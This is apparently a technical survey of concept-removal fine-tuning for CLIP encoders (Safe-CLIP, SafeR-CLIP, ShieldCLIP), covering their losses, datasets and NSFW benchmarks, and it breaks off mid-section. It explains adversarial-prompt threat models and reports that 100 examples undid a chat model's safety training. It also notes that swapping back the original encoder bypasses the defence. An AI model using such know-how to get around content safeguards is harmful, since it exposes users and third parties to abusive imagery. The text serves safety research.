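# Robustness of NSFW Concept Removal in Vision-Language Encoders to Adversarial Prompts and Images

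## What these encoders do and what it means to remove a concept from one

A vision-language encoder maps text and images into one shared vector space, so that a caption and a picture of the same thing are close together. The standard example is CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training), which OpenAI published in 2021. Search engines, image generators and captioning models use these encoders as ready-made components. They inherit the encoder's useful knowledge, but also whatever sexual, violent or hateful associations it learned from the web.

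Poppi, Poppi and colleagues (2023), in *Safe-CLIP*, tried to deal with this inside the encoder. They trained CLIP further on matched safe and unsafe examples, so that an unsafe input would get roughly the same vector as a safe one. The resulting model, also called Safe-CLIP, is the main example of this redirection fine-tuning. It targets "NSFW" ("not safe for work") concepts, which here cover twenty categories, including nudity, violence, hate and drug use. The paper's full title uses the word "removing", but how far the concepts are removed depends on what that word means and on how hard someone tries to recover them.

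### How CLIP makes text and pictures comparable

CLIP consists of two neural networks, a text encoder that takes a caption and an image encoder that takes a picture. Each outputs a list of numbers called an embedding, and the two lists have the same length. A single number in an embedding usually means nothing to a human reader. The whole list can be treated as an arrow in space, and the arrow's direction is what matters.

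Cosine similarity measures how far two embeddings agree in direction. It is the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

The numerator multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products, and the denominator multiplies the lengths of the two arrows. The result is 1 for arrows that point the same way, 0 for arrows at right angles and −1 for arrows that point in opposite directions.

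Real CLIP embeddings have hundreds of entries, but three are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose the caption "a dog on a beach" has the embedding (2, 1, 2) and a photograph of a dog on a beach has (1, 2, 2). Multiplying the matching entries and adding the products gives 2 + 2 + 4 = 8. Each embedding has length 3, the square root of 4 + 1 + 4, so the similarity is 8/(3 × 3), or about 0.89. For a photograph of a car park with the embedding (2, −2, −1), the products with the caption add up to 4 − 2 − 2 = 0, so the similarity is 0. Doubling every entry in any of these embeddings would not change the similarities, since they depend only on the angle between embeddings.

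Training gives the directions their meaning. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, collected 400 million image-text pairs from public internet sources, searching for pairs whose text contained one of 500,000 search terms. They then trained both encoders together, from scratch, to match images with their captions. A batch of N pairs has N × N possible image-caption combinations, of which only N are real. Training raises the cosine similarity of the N real combinations and lowers that of the other N² − N. Radford and colleagues used batches of 32,768 pairs, so each step included 32,768 real combinations and more than a billion wrong ones.

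The model learns concepts without anyone specifying them, because recognizing anything that distinguishes one caption's picture from another's lowers the training loss. This applies to blood and nudity as much as to dogs.

These encoders can also classify pictures without further training. One embeds a short description of each category and assigns each picture to the category whose description has the nearest embedding.

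### Where the encoder sits in larger systems

Cross-modal search is the most direct use of these encoders. The search engine embeds every picture in its collection once, embeds the user's query when it arrives, and returns the pictures whose embeddings have the highest cosine similarity to the query's. A picture can also be the query, with texts as the results. Because the ranking depends only on the encoder's embeddings, a query whose embedding lands among those of violent pictures will return violent pictures.

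In an image generator, the text encoder turns the prompt into vectors that guide the image. Stable Diffusion, an openly released generator, starts from random noise and removes a little of it at each of several dozen steps until a picture remains. Its design comes from *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (2021), which introduced cross-attention to let text guide this process. At every step, each region of the picture draws on the word vectors most relevant to it. CompVis' *Stable Diffusion v1-1 Model Card* lists the text encoder as a fixed, pretrained CLIP ViT-L/14.

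For search, CLIP condenses a whole text into one vector, while Stable Diffusion uses what its model card calls the "non-pooled" output, which has one vector for each word or word fragment. A fine-tuned text encoder that feeds a generator therefore has to get a whole sequence of vectors right.

Because the text encoder is a separate part, a developer can swap in a fine-tuned one and leave the generator unchanged, or "frozen". Poppi and colleagues did this with Stable Diffusion v1.4. *A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Kim and Qi, 2025) lists as a strength that one repaired encoder can serve any generator that depends on CLIP. In practice, the generator has to be one that uses the same version of the encoder, and Stable Diffusion 2 uses a different version from Stable Diffusion 1.

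Captioning models use CLIP's image encoder. The usual example is LLaVA, a chatbot that answers questions about pictures. In *Visual Instruction Tuning*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2023) passed each picture through the encoder and multiplied the resulting features Z by a trainable matrix W. The product, H = W · Z, has the same format as a language model's word vectors, so the language model can process the picture as if it were extra words. They trained W first, on 595,000 image-caption pairs, and then W and the language model together on 158,000 examples of instructions and answers, keeping the CLIP encoder frozen throughout. *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) describes a small neural network in place of the single matrix, again with CLIP frozen. This arrangement doesn't use CLIP's text encoder, so making a captioning model safer by removing a concept from CLIP means changing the image encoder.

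### How unsafe associations get in

OpenAI's introduction to the model, *CLIP*, describes the training data as "unfiltered, highly varied, and highly noisy". OpenAI never released the dataset, as *Who's in and who's out?* (2024) points out, so outsiders cannot count the unsafe pairs in it and must rely on the model's behaviour for evidence that it learned unsafe concepts.

Some of the best evidence that CLIP encodes a concept of objectionable content comes from Schramowski, Tauchmann and Kersting (2022). In *Can Machines Help Us Answering Question 16 in Datasheets*, they tested whether CLIP could recognise morally objectionable pictures, using photographs that volunteers had rated from morally bad to morally good. They kept CLIP's weights fixed and learned only a pair of text-like prompts to compare with each picture. The largest CLIP model they tried classified 96.3% of the pictures correctly.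 With the same mid-sized image network, the version trained on CLIP's web data reached 90.6%, while versions trained on the hand-labelled ImageNet collections reached at most 85.0%, so network size alone does not explain the result. The comparison is not perfectly clean, since the ImageNet versions were tuned differently and had far less training data, but it suggests that CLIP had already learned the concept and the prompts only had to pick it out.

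The associations also surface even when the text doesn't mention them. *Safe Latent Diffusion* (Schramowski, Brack and colleagues, 2022) used CLIP embeddings to search LAION, a web-scraped collection on which Stable Diffusion was trained, for the neutral phrase "Japanese body". Of the 100 nearest images, 90% showed explicit nudity, compared with an average of 22% across fifty countries. This reflects the collection as much as the encoder. The paper also introduced I2P, a benchmark of 4,703 user-written Stable Diffusion prompts that tend to produce inappropriate images. An automatic text filter rated only 1.5% of the prompts as toxic, yet Stable Diffusion v1.4 produced inappropriate images from them 39% of the time.

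Fine-tuning the encoder is one of several remedies:

- Developers can filter the training data, as those of Stable Diffusion 2.0 did for the generator, though not for its text encoder.
- They can run a classifier on finished pictures and withhold the ones it flags, which is what Stable Diffusion's built-in safety checker does until someone switches it off.
- They can steer the generation itself, as Safe Latent Diffusion does by pushing each denoising step away from a written description of inappropriate content.

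The one direct comparison of CLIP with an encoder trained on filtered data is discouraging. Poppi and colleagues used unsafe text queries to search a pool of ordinary web pictures mixed with real nude photographs. CLIP's top result was a nude photograph 57.1% of the time, compared with 55.6% for an encoder of the same size trained on data filtered for NSFW content. When pictures of harm and discrimination replaced the nude photographs, the encoder trained on filtered data ranked one first 64.0% of the time, compared with 47.8% for CLIP. These results cover only one filtered dataset, so they don't rule out filtering, but they do explain why the researchers chose to repair an existing encoder.

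### What "removed" can mean

The word covers three different claims, and the literature slides between them.

In the weakest sense of removal, ordinary requests no longer produce unsafe images, or do so less often. These requests may be plain descriptions typed by a user or prompts from a benchmark such as I2P. Testing a sample of prompts can establish this kind of removal, at least for prompts that resemble the sample.

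A far stronger claim is that no wording, nonsense string or image can produce the output. A single successful prompt disproves this claim, but no sample of failed attacks can prove it, because each failure shows only that one particular attack did not work.

Another claim is that the information is gone from the weights. If so, someone who has the model file could not find the concept in the network's internal activations. Relearning (restoring the concept by further training on a small amount of data) would also be no quicker than teaching the concept to a model that had never had it.

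Removing a concept in one of these senses does not guarantee removing it in the others. An encoder could retain everything it learned about nudity but never let it through to the final embedding. An encoder could also lose the concept completely and the system could still produce a nude image, because the generator is frozen. The generator's training data, as CompVis acknowledges, contained adult material, and a new text encoder doesn't change the generator's weights. The generator can still draw everything it could before, provided that some input yields vectors in the right region.

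Kim and Qi blur the claims by describing erasure in two different ways. Their formal definition requires that a prompt which includes the erased concept not produce an image typical of it. Elsewhere they describe erasure as preventing the concept "across all inputs". A meaningless string that happens to produce a nude picture does not include the concept in any plain sense, so a model that produces one from such a string could still meet the formal definition without meeting the broader description.

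Safe-CLIP's stated goal is similarly narrow. Poppi and colleagues want the encoder to give an unsafe sentence nearly the same embedding as a cleaned-up version of that sentence. This goal constrains only the encoder's output, and the output alone cannot show whether the inner layers never represented the unsafe part or represented it and then discarded it.

The distinction recently gained some legal weight through the European Union's ban on "nudification" apps, which has applied since 2 December 2026 (European Commission, *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*). According to the European Audiovisual Observatory (2026), the ban also covers systems that lack adequate safeguards to "reliably prevent" such output under foreseeable misuse.

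### Attacks, and how researchers count them

An adversarial prompt is text chosen by search or optimisation to make a model produce what its developers trained it to avoid. It may look like an ordinary sentence or like gibberish. Researchers sort attacks by how much access the attacker has to the model.

In a white-box attack, the attacker has full access to the defended model's weights and can calculate how each change to the input would affect the output. This is realistic for CLIP and Stable Diffusion, whose weights anyone can download. In a black-box attack, the attacker has no access to the defended model's weights and often reuses prompts found by attacking another model, such as the original CLIP.

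Surviving a black-box attack is weaker evidence of removal than surviving a white-box attack. A prompt optimised against the original CLIP relies on the exact positions of that model's embeddings, and almost any further training shifts those positions. Old prompts may therefore stop working even though a new search could still find prompts that evoke the concept.

The usual score is the attack success rate, the share of attack prompts whose output a detector flags as unsafe. The choice of detector and its threshold can change this rate considerably.

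Two detectors recur in this literature. NudeNet looks for nudity. It locates exposed body parts in a picture and attaches a confidence score to each, and researchers choose the score above which a detection counts. *SafeDiffusion-R1* (2026), for example, sets the bar at 0.6 and counts body parts instead of pictures, finding 646 in what Stable Diffusion v1.4 produces from I2P. (That a 2026 paper still tests a generator from 2022 is typical of the field.)

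Q16 is a classifier that Schramowski, Tauchmann and Kersting built from CLIP to detect inappropriate content in general, including violence and offensive symbols. It is named after the sixteenth question on a standard form for documenting datasets, which asks about offensive or threatening material. Q16 is often used to check whether unsafe concepts have been removed from CLIP, even though it is itself a CLIP model that still has them.

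Many studies combine the two detectors and count a picture as unsafe if either flags it, a rule that goes back to *Safe Latent Diffusion*. Schramowski and colleagues warned in that paper that Q16 tends to flag some safe pictures as unsafe. The strongest setting of their method cut the share of flagged pictures on I2P from 39% to 9%, and they estimated the false-positive rate at about 9% as well. A score in the high single digits on I2P may therefore mean that hardly any unsafe pictures are left.

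## How fine-tuning redirects unsafe text and images

Safe-CLIP's training is built around one condition on the encoder's output. Call CLIP's original text encoder T₀ and the fine-tuned one T, and imagine a function c that deletes the unsafe content from any sentence and leaves the rest alone. For an unsafe sentence t′, Poppi and colleagues wanted

T(t′) ≈ T(c(t′)) ≈ T₀(c(t′))

where ≈ stands for a high cosine similarity. The left half requires the new encoder to give an unsafe sentence nearly the same vector as its cleaned version. On its own this would be easy to satisfy, since an encoder that sent every sentence to the same point would pass. The right half rules that out by fixing where the vector has to be, namely where the original CLIP would have put the cleaned sentence. It also keeps the encoder compatible with a frozen generator, which learned to work with T₀'s vectors. The same condition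 applies to pictures, with V for the new image encoder and V₀ for the original.

Nobody has a program that computes c, so Poppi and colleagues worked backwards. They started with harmless captions and had a language model write an unsafe version of each, so they already had the cleaned version of every unsafe caption.

The condition covers every possible unsafe sentence, but training enforces it only on the pairs in the dataset. The method relies on generalisation for all other inputs, and training does not search for inputs on which the encoder fails. Poppi and colleagues acknowledge that their method is not guaranteed to work, and suggest a larger and more varied dataset as a remedy.

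### Building the dataset

The researchers began with 100 pairs of safe and unsafe sentences spread over the twenty NSFW categories. They wrote some by hand and generated the rest with Vicuna, an open chatbot model. They then used the pairs to fine-tune Llama 2-Chat, Meta's openly released chat model, to turn safe captions into unsafe ones. Before fine-tuning, the model tended to refuse or return the caption unchanged, and GPT-3.5 judged only 9.3% of its rewrites to be NSFW. Fine-tuning raised this to 75.0%. The 100 examples were enough to undo the model's safety training, and the tuned model also produced kinds of unsafe content that were not among them.

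Next came preference tuning, which trains a model on pairs of answers where one is marked as better. People usually do the marking, but here a formula did it. For each safe caption, the researchers sampled two rewrites and scored each one:

score = CLIP similarity to the safe caption + (1 if GPT-3.5 judges the rewrite unsafe, otherwise 0)

An unsafe rewrite with a similarity of 0.6 scores 1.6, which is higher than the score of a harmless one with a similarity of 0.9. Between two unsafe rewrites, the one closer to the original caption scores higher. Human raters agreed with the formula's ranking 76.4% of the time. Preference tuning raised the share of NSFW rewrites only slightly, to 79.1%, but Poppi and colleagues' examples suggest it kept the rewrites closer to the original scenes.

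They then applied the tuned model to captions from COCO, a collection of everyday photographs captioned by people. For each caption, they asked for content from one randomly chosen category, which kept the categories balanced. A publicly available image generator tuned on NSFW material produced a picture for each unsafe caption. Detectors flagged 77.9% of its pictures, compared with 43.8% for Stable Diffusion v1.4 given the same captions.

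The resulting dataset, ViSU (Visual Safe-Unsafe), has about 165,000 sets of four items: a real photograph v, its caption t, an unsafe caption t′ and an unsafe picture v′. Poppi and colleagues released the text portion, which has 169,000 rows, only to verified researchers, and they have withheld the unsafe pictures.

### How well the pairs match

ViSU's quality matters because the losses treat every pair as correct. In a user study of 1,000 of the sets, 20 participants judged 89.6% of the supposedly unsafe captions to be unsafe, but only 73.2% of the supposedly unsafe images. They found the safe and unsafe captions coherent with each other 82.8% of the time.

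Some of the mismatches are severe. *SafeR-CLIP* (Yousaf, Fioresi et al., 2025) gives the example of a caption about a gun on a table next to a child, which is paired with a safe caption about a bundt cake on a table next to fruit. Another caption, about a man stealing from a cash register, is paired with one about a snowboarder in mid-air. No cleaning function could turn the theft caption into the snowboarder caption, because the theft caption doesn't mention snow. An encoder trained on such a pair can only memorise it or learn something vaguer, such as moving captions about theft towards leisure scenes in general.

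Some of the items generated as unsafe are also harmless. In *ShieldCLIP*, Poppi, Cappelletti and colleagues (2026), members of the Safe-CLIP group, measured this on ViSUv2, a newer dataset they built in a similar way but with different language and image models. They labelled each generated caption and picture separately and found that only 52.3% of the pairs were unsafe in both. In 30.5%, the caption was unsafe but the picture was harmless, as a caption about fraud might produce a picture of an ordinary office. In 8.4%, only the picture was unsafe, and in 8.8% both were harmless.

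Automatic classifiers did this labelling, and a majority of human raters agreed with them on 86% of captions and 81% of pictures. ViSU's own proportions may differ. But Safe-CLIP's losses treat every generated item as unsafe, so each harmless one trains the encoder to move an embedding it should have left in place.

### Four losses and a frozen copy

Before training starts, the researchers copy both of CLIP's encoders and freeze the copies, T₀ and V₀. The trainable encoders, T and V, start out identical to them. Every loss compares a vector from a trainable encoder with one from a frozen encoder, so the targets stay fixed as T and V change.

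Two of the losses redirect unsafe inputs, and the other two preserve the treatment of safe ones. Each job has one loss that uses plain cosine similarity and one that uses the contrastive formula from CLIP's original training. The cosine losses, averaged over a batch, are:

- **Redirection:** −[cos(T(t′), T₀(t)) + cos(V(v′), V₀(v))]
- **Preservation:** −[cos(T(t), T₀(t)) + cos(V(v), V₀(v))]

Because of the minus signs, lowering the loss raises the similarity. The redirection loss moves the embedding of each unsafe caption toward the original CLIP embedding of its safe counterpart, and does the same for images. The preservation loss keeps the embeddings of safe captions and images close to their original values.

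The contrastive losses work across text and images. For a batch of N matched vectors aᵢ and bᵢ, define

match(a, b) = −(1/N) Σᵢ { log[exp(cos(aᵢ, bᵢ)/τ) / Σⱼ exp(cos(aᵢ, bⱼ)/τ)] + log[exp(cos(aᵢ, bᵢ)/τ) / Σⱼ exp(cos(aⱼ, bᵢ)/τ)] }

where τ is a "temperature" that sets how sharply the formula distinguishes between similar scores. The first logarithm measures how well aᵢ picks out its own partner from all the b's in the batch, and the second does the reverse. The two losses are then:

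- **Redirection:** match(T(t′), V₀(v)) + match(V(v′), T₀(t))
- **Preservation:** match(T(t), V₀(v)) + match(V(v), T₀(t))

Fine-tuning trains the encoders to match an unsafe caption to the safe image and an unsafe image to the safe caption. The total loss is a weighted sum of all four loss terms.

Suppose τ is 0.1 in the contrastive formula and the batch has only two photographs. An unsafe caption has a similarity of 0.6 to its designated photograph and 0.4 to the other one. The fraction in the first logarithm is e⁶/(e⁶ + e⁴), about 0.88, so the caption adds 0.13 to the loss. If the similarity to the other photograph is also 0.6, the fraction falls to 0.5 and the caption adds 0.69. Training would then push the caption away from the other photograph, even if that photograph suited it just as well. Poppi and colleagues used batches of 128, so training pushed each caption away from 127 photographs.

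Both kinds of loss turn out to be necessary. Poppi and colleagues searched a mixture of safe and unsafe items with unsafe queries and counted how often the designated safe partner came first (recall at 1). This test is strict because any other safe item counts as a miss. With unsafe captions as queries, CLIP scored 2.0%, a version trained without the redirection losses scored 1.6%, and the full Safe-CLIP scored 8.0%. Dropping the cosine losses barely changed that score (8.2%), but it cut the score for unsafe image queries from 19.1% to 13.7%. It also lowered accuracy in ordinary searches for a safe photograph's caption from 45.3% to 41.5%.

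Dropping the contrastive losses is much worse. In *ShieldCLIP*, Poppi and colleagues trained a version of their newer model with cosine losses only. Unsafe captions never retrieved an unsafe picture as the top result, but unsafe pictures retrieved an unsafe caption every time. Images generated with this encoder also bore little relation to their prompts. Cosine losses pull each vector towards its target but do nothing to keep different captions apart, so the space loses the structure that makes search possible.

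All of these losses compare a single vector per caption, so they only indirectly affect the word-by-word vectors that Stable Diffusion uses, through the weights that produce both.

### Small changes to the weights

Poppi and colleagues didn't retrain all of CLIP's weights. They used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves each weight matrix W as it is and learns a correction made from two thin matrices:

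W_new = W + B · A

If W has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, it has a million entries. At rank 16, which they used for both encoders, B is 1,000 by 16 and A is 16 by 1,000. That makes 32,000 trainable numbers, about 3% of the full matrix. (DES and TEA, two later methods, change only the text encoder.)

After training, developers can add the correction to W and discard the adapter. Poppi and colleagues point out that someone who receives only the merged model cannot easily recover the original weights. They also argue that this makes the method safer than a filter on finished pictures, which a user can disable by editing the code. Both arguments hold when the original weights are secret, but CLIP's are public, so anyone running Stable Diffusion on their own computer can put the old text encoder back.

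Both the goal and the losses concern only the encoder's output, and no loss term penalises the inner layers for representing an unsafe concept. Poppi and colleagues advise against removing all unsafe content from CLIP's original training data, because they think their fine-tuning would not work on a model that had never learned the unsafe concepts.

### Redirecting to the nearest safe caption

SafeR-CLIP, from a group at the University of Central Florida, keeps most of this design but redirects unsafe inputs to different targets. It came out in November 2025 and appeared in the AAAI conference proceedings in March 2026. Yousaf and colleagues argue that Safe-CLIP damages the encoder unnecessarily, partly because its targets are often poor matches for the unsafe inputs and partly because its contrastive loss pushes those inputs away from every other safe caption or photograph in the batch,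 including suitable ones.

They fix the targets by ignoring ViSU's pairing. For each unsafe caption, they use the original CLIP text encoder to find the most similar safe caption in the dataset, and use that caption and its photograph as the new target. For the caption about the gun and the child, the new target is a caption about a kid sitting at a table with some food. Because the new targets are closer, fine-tuning should disturb the rest of the embedding space less. The search happens once, before training, so it doesn't slow training down.

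Using the single nearest caption worked better than averaging the nearest two or three. Averaging three lowered recall at 1 for unsafe image queries on ViSU from 24.6% to 19.4% and barely changed general accuracy.

To deal with the wrongly repelled items, Yousaf and colleagues replaced the contrastive redirection loss with one that has a single "hard negative", meaning one carefully chosen thing to move away from. For an unsafe picture, this is its own unsafe caption. Writing t̂ for the nearest safe caption, the loss for one picture is

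log(1 + exp(cos(V(v′), T₀(t′)) − cos(V(v′), T₀(t̂))))

with a mirror-image version for unsafe captions. Say an unsafe picture has a similarity of 0.8 to its unsafe caption and 0.3 to the safe one. The difference is 0.5, and the loss is log(1 + e^0.5), or about 0.97. If training brings the similarities to 0.2 and 0.7, the difference is −0.5 and the loss falls to log(1 + e^−0.5), about 0.47. Other safe captions don't appear in the formula, so this loss never pushes the picture away from them.

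The loss also never reaches zero. Cosine similarities lie between −1 and 1, so the difference cannot go below −2, where the loss is still about 0.13. Its slope, which determines how strongly it pushes, is 0.62 in the first case and 0.38 in the second, so it keeps pushing quite hard on pictures that are already closer to the safe caption. (Real similarities between CLIP's captions and pictures cover a much narrower range than in this example. ViSU's unsafe captions and the pictures drawn from them average about 0.3.)

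Finally, Yousaf and colleagues changed the order of training. They sorted the pairs into easy, medium and hard by how similar the unsafe caption already was to its safe target. The first training pass used only easy pairs, the second added medium ones, and the other seven used all the pairs. They kept Safe-CLIP's preservation losses and rank-16 adapters.

### What redirection costs

Zero-shot accuracy measures how well the encoder classifies pictures without further training. It is a good check on whether fine-tuning has damaged the encoder, because subjects such as cars and flowers have nothing to do with NSFW content. Yousaf and colleagues averaged it over eleven datasets, including ImageNet and sets of pets, cars, flowers and textures. *ShieldCLIP* reports a separate comparison on six datasets, and only Caltech-101 appears in both groups.

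| Encoder | Average accuracy on eleven collections (Yousaf and colleagues) | Average accuracy on six collections (*ShieldCLIP*) |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 74.3% | 80.2% |
| CLIP fine-tuned on safe pairs only | 67.3% | not tested |
| Safe-CLIP | 52.2% | 73.4% |
| SafeR-CLIP | 60.2% | 77.1% |
| ShieldCLIP | not tested | 78.6% |

On the eleven collections, Safe-CLIP's accuracy is 22.1 points lower than CLIP's, a drop of close to a third. About 7 of those points are not due to redirection, because fine-tuning on ViSU's safe pairs with only the preservation losses lowers accuracy by that much. On the flower collection, accuracy falls from 77.7% for CLIP to 60.5% after safe-only training and 43.6% for Safe-CLIP.

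The original Safe-CLIP paper showed little sign of a loss this large. Safe-CLIP retrieved safe captions and photographs more accurately than CLIP, ranking the right caption first 45.3% of the time instead of 39.8%. But the training and test photographs both came from COCO, so part of the gain came from fitting COCO. A fairer comparison is with the version that Poppi and colleagues trained without redirection, which reached 48.1%. They also reported that the LLaVA 1.5 chatbot dropped from 87.0% to 82.8% on a test of recognizing objects in pictures when it used Safe-CLIP's image encoder.

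SafeR-CLIP recovers 8 of the lost accuracy points. Yousaf and colleagues added their changes one at a time and found that the new loss accounted for 4.2 points, the nearest-caption targets for 2.2 and the ordering for 1.6. The new loss also raised the rate at which unsafe captions retrieved their designated safe photographs from ViSU, from 14.5% to 28.0%. This at least partly supports their diagnosis that the old loss harmed both accuracy and redirection. Still, SafeR-CLIP remains 14 points below CLIP and 7 below the version trained on safe pairs alone, so poor targets and wrongly repelled items cannot fully explain the drop in accuracy. The pattern is similar on SigLIP, another vision-language encoder, where Safe-CLIP's method lowered accuracy from 83.8% to 71.3% and SafeR-CLIP's lowered it to 76.6%.

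The two columns of the table show the same ranking, but the losses differ in size. Safe-CLIP loses less than 7 points on the six collections. The choice of collections must explain some of the difference, as a few of the six are easy (CLIP scores 99.7% on one). Training may also explain some of it. Yousaf and colleagues retrained Safe-CLIP with different settings, and their copy redirects more unsafe captions to the designated photograph (14.5%, compared with 8.0% for the original). An encoder that redirects more may well lose more points. The 22-point figure is therefore best read as the loss for their version of Safe-CLIP.

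Better classification does not necessarily mean better generated images. In *ShieldCLIP*, Poppi and colleagues compared 30,000 images generated from ordinary COCO captions with real photographs using FID, which measures the distance between two sets of images (lower is better). Stable Diffusion v1.4 scored 14.7 with its own text encoder, 15.7 with Safe-CLIP's and 25.4 with SafeR-CLIP's. SafeR-CLIP's images also matched their captions less well than Safe-CLIP's. Yousaf and colleagues had found the two encoders about equal on a different set of harmless prompts, with SafeR-CLIP very slightly ahead, but they measured only how well the images matched the prompts, not how realistic they were.

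ShieldCLIP tries to reduce the trade-off between redirecting unsafe content and preserving the rest. It uses its separate labels to redirect only the items labelled unsafe and hold the harmless generated ones in place. Better labels seem to ease the trade-off but not remove it. With the loss weights set to favour preservation most strongly, 18.9% of unsafe captions still retrieved an unsafe picture first, and the FID was 15.1. The strongest redirection setting reduced that share to 1.5% but raised the FID to 19.6.

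The same paper has good evidence that results depend heavily on the training pairs. Training Safe-CLIP's original method on the newer data, while still treating every generated item as unsafe, reduced the share of unsafe images on I2P from 21.8% to 8.1%. Many of Safe-CLIP's failures to redirect unsafe content apparently came from a gap in its training data.

Neither the SafeR-CLIP paper nor its supplement tests the encoder with adversarial prompts or altered images. The closest thing is ImageNet-A, one of the eleven collections, which is sometimes described as "natural adversarial examples". It consists of unaltered photographs that ordinary classifiers get wrong, and Yousaf and colleagues used it only to measure accuracy. Their safety tests used I2P, where SafeR-CLIP did about as well as Safe-CLIP, along with ViSU, real NSFW photographs and NSFWCaps, a new benchmark of more closely matched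 pairs. When Poppi and colleagues later ran both encoders on three existing sets of adversarial prompts for *ShieldCLIP*, SafeR-CLIP did slightly worse than Safe-CLIP as measured by NudeNet and Q16, but better as measured by a different detector.

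## Rephrased and unfamiliar wording

Prompts that nobody designed to defeat the encoder, such as ordinary users' requests, indirect descriptions and misspellings, are a simple test of how far Safe-CLIP's redirection extends beyond its training pairs. Unlike optimised prompts, they require no technical skill or access to the model, and some of the people who write them aren't trying to get an unsafe image.

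### Familiar and unfamiliar prompts

In the central test, Poppi and colleagues put their Safe-CLIP text encoder into Stable Diffusion v1.4 and generated five images for each prompt from two datasets. One was the test split of ViSU, whose unsafe captions came from the same language model as the training captions, and the other was I2P, whose prompts came from real users. The researchers used NudeNet and Q16 together to identify unsafe images.

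The share of unsafe images fell from 26.2% to 3.6% on ViSU, a cut of 86%, but only from 35.7% to 22.2% on I2P, a cut of 38%. With Stable Diffusion v2.0 and its larger text encoder, the cuts were 93% on ViSU and 53% on I2P.

I2P may simply be a harder set. The same paper's results for other defences, none of which trained on ViSU, help to check this. One defence is a negative prompt, a second text that describes what the image should not contain, which the generator steers away from. Safe Latent Diffusion steers in a similar way, with adjustable strength. ESD fine-tunes the generator itself to drop a named concept, in this case nudity.

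| Defence on Stable Diffusion v1.4 | Unsafe images, I2P | Cut | Unsafe images, ViSU | Cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.7% | | 26.2% | |
| Safe-CLIP | 22.2% | 38% | 3.6% | 86% |
| Negative prompts | 24.4% | 32% | 16.9% | 35% |
| Safe Latent Diffusion, weak | 25.6% | 28% | 17.7% | 32% |
| Safe Latent Diffusion, strong | 13.5% | 62% | 5.6% | 79% |
| ESD (nudity) | 30.1% | 16% | 17.2% | 34% |

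Every defence does better on ViSU than on I2P, but Safe-CLIP's gap of 48 percentage points is by far the largest. Safe-CLIP beats the strong version of Safe Latent Diffusion on ViSU but does clearly worse on I2P, so anyone who looked only at the ViSU results would pick the wrong defence for real users' prompts.

Yousaf and colleagues used their retrained copy of Safe-CLIP and a different way of combining the detectors, and found a narrower gap, with cuts of 57% on I2P and 82% on ViSU. They also tested an encoder fine-tuned only on safe pairs, which lowered the I2P figure from 37.1% to 34.4%, so most of Safe-CLIP's effect comes from redirection.

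### Possible reasons for the gap

The two sets contain different mixtures of content, but this can't account for much of the gap between their results, because Safe-CLIP doesn't seem to handle some kinds of content much worse than others. Poppi and colleagues sorted both sets into I2P's seven categories. On I2P, unsafe images fell from 24.8% to 15.9% for sexual prompts (a 36% cut) and from 52.2% to 32.7% for shocking ones (37%). The cuts in the other five categories were between 35% and 43%. On ViSU, the cuts ranged from 76% to 89%, so even the smallest was much larger than the largest on I2P.

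The detectors may account for more of the gap. Schramowski and colleagues put false alarms at about 9% on I2P, and these stay in the score however well a defence works, which hides part of its effect. Suppose 9 in every 100 I2P images were false alarms both with and without Safe-CLIP. Excluding them, Safe-CLIP would lower the score from 26.7% to 13.2%, a cut of about half instead of 38%. ViSU can't have nearly as many false alarms, since Safe-CLIP's whole score there is 3.6%. This rough correction suggests that false alarms explain some of the gap but leave most of it unexplained.

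Style is another possible explanation. Common words in I2P include "realistic", "detailed" and "portrait", which people add to prompts to get a certain look. ViSU's captions are plain descriptions of a scene, like the COCO captions they came from, so Safe-CLIP was never trained to redirect text written in the I2P style.

I2P's prompts are also much less explicit. GPT-3.5 judged 79.1% of ViSU's unsafe captions to be NSFW, but only 13.9% of I2P's prompts. This could be a serious problem for redirection, because a prompt with no unsafe words resembles the safe captions whose embeddings the preservation losses train the encoder to keep. The encoder may therefore leave the prompt's embedding almost unchanged, and the frozen generator would then add the unsafe content from its own learned associations.

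ESD's results give some support to this explanation. In the sexual category, ESD reduced unsafe images by 65% on ViSU (from 24.4% to 8.6%) but by only 29% on I2P (from 24.8% to 17.7%). ESD wasn't trained on ViSU, so familiarity with the captions can't explain the gap. Safe-CLIP's reductions in the same category were 83% on ViSU and 36% on I2P. Negative prompts and Safe Latent Diffusion show little or no gap between the two datasets in this category, perhaps because they push every image away from the same description, whatever the user wrote.

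Style and explicitness are hard to separate because I2P differs from ViSU in both. Rewriting each I2P prompt as a plain caption with the same content, or adding the usual style words to ViSU's captions, could show whether style affects the score, but Poppi and colleagues did neither. The newer training pairs in *ShieldCLIP* greatly improved the original method's I2P score, but they differed from ViSU's in several ways, so this result doesn't separate the effects of style and explicitness either.

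### Counting exposed body parts

A later test on I2P looked only at nudity and counted exposed body parts instead of images. *Mitigating Sexual Content Generation via Embedding Distortion in Text-conditioned Diffusion Models* (Ahn and Jung, 2025) used NudeNet to count them in images from Stable Diffusion v1.5 and found 851 without a defence and 404 with Safe-CLIP, a 53% reduction.

These totals sound worse than they are. Feet, bellies and armpits make up 482 of the 851 and 250 of the 404, and many of those would be unremarkable in a beach photograph. The more explicit parts fell further:

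| Body part | No defence | Safe-CLIP | Cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genitalia | 64 | 13 | 80% |
| Buttocks | 62 | 24 | 61% |
| Female breasts | 196 | 89 | 55% |
| Male breasts | 47 | 28 | 40% |
| Feet, bellies and armpits | 482 | 250 | 48% |

So Safe-CLIP is better at suppressing the most explicit nudity than the headline count implies. Still, 89 detections of female breasts is a lot for an encoder that is supposed to have lost the concept, especially with prompts that nobody optimised. (The number of affected images could be smaller, since one image can contribute several body parts.)

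### New scenes with explicit wording

NSFWCaps, the benchmark that Yousaf and colleagues built for SafeR-CLIP, changes the scenes but keeps the unsafe content explicit. They started with captions from NoCaps, a collection of photographs with many objects that are rare or absent in COCO. They then used Llama 3, a newer language model than the one used for ViSU, to add something unsafe to each caption and leave the rest unchanged. For example, the model added a handgun next to the vase in a caption about a vase of white flowers on a table.

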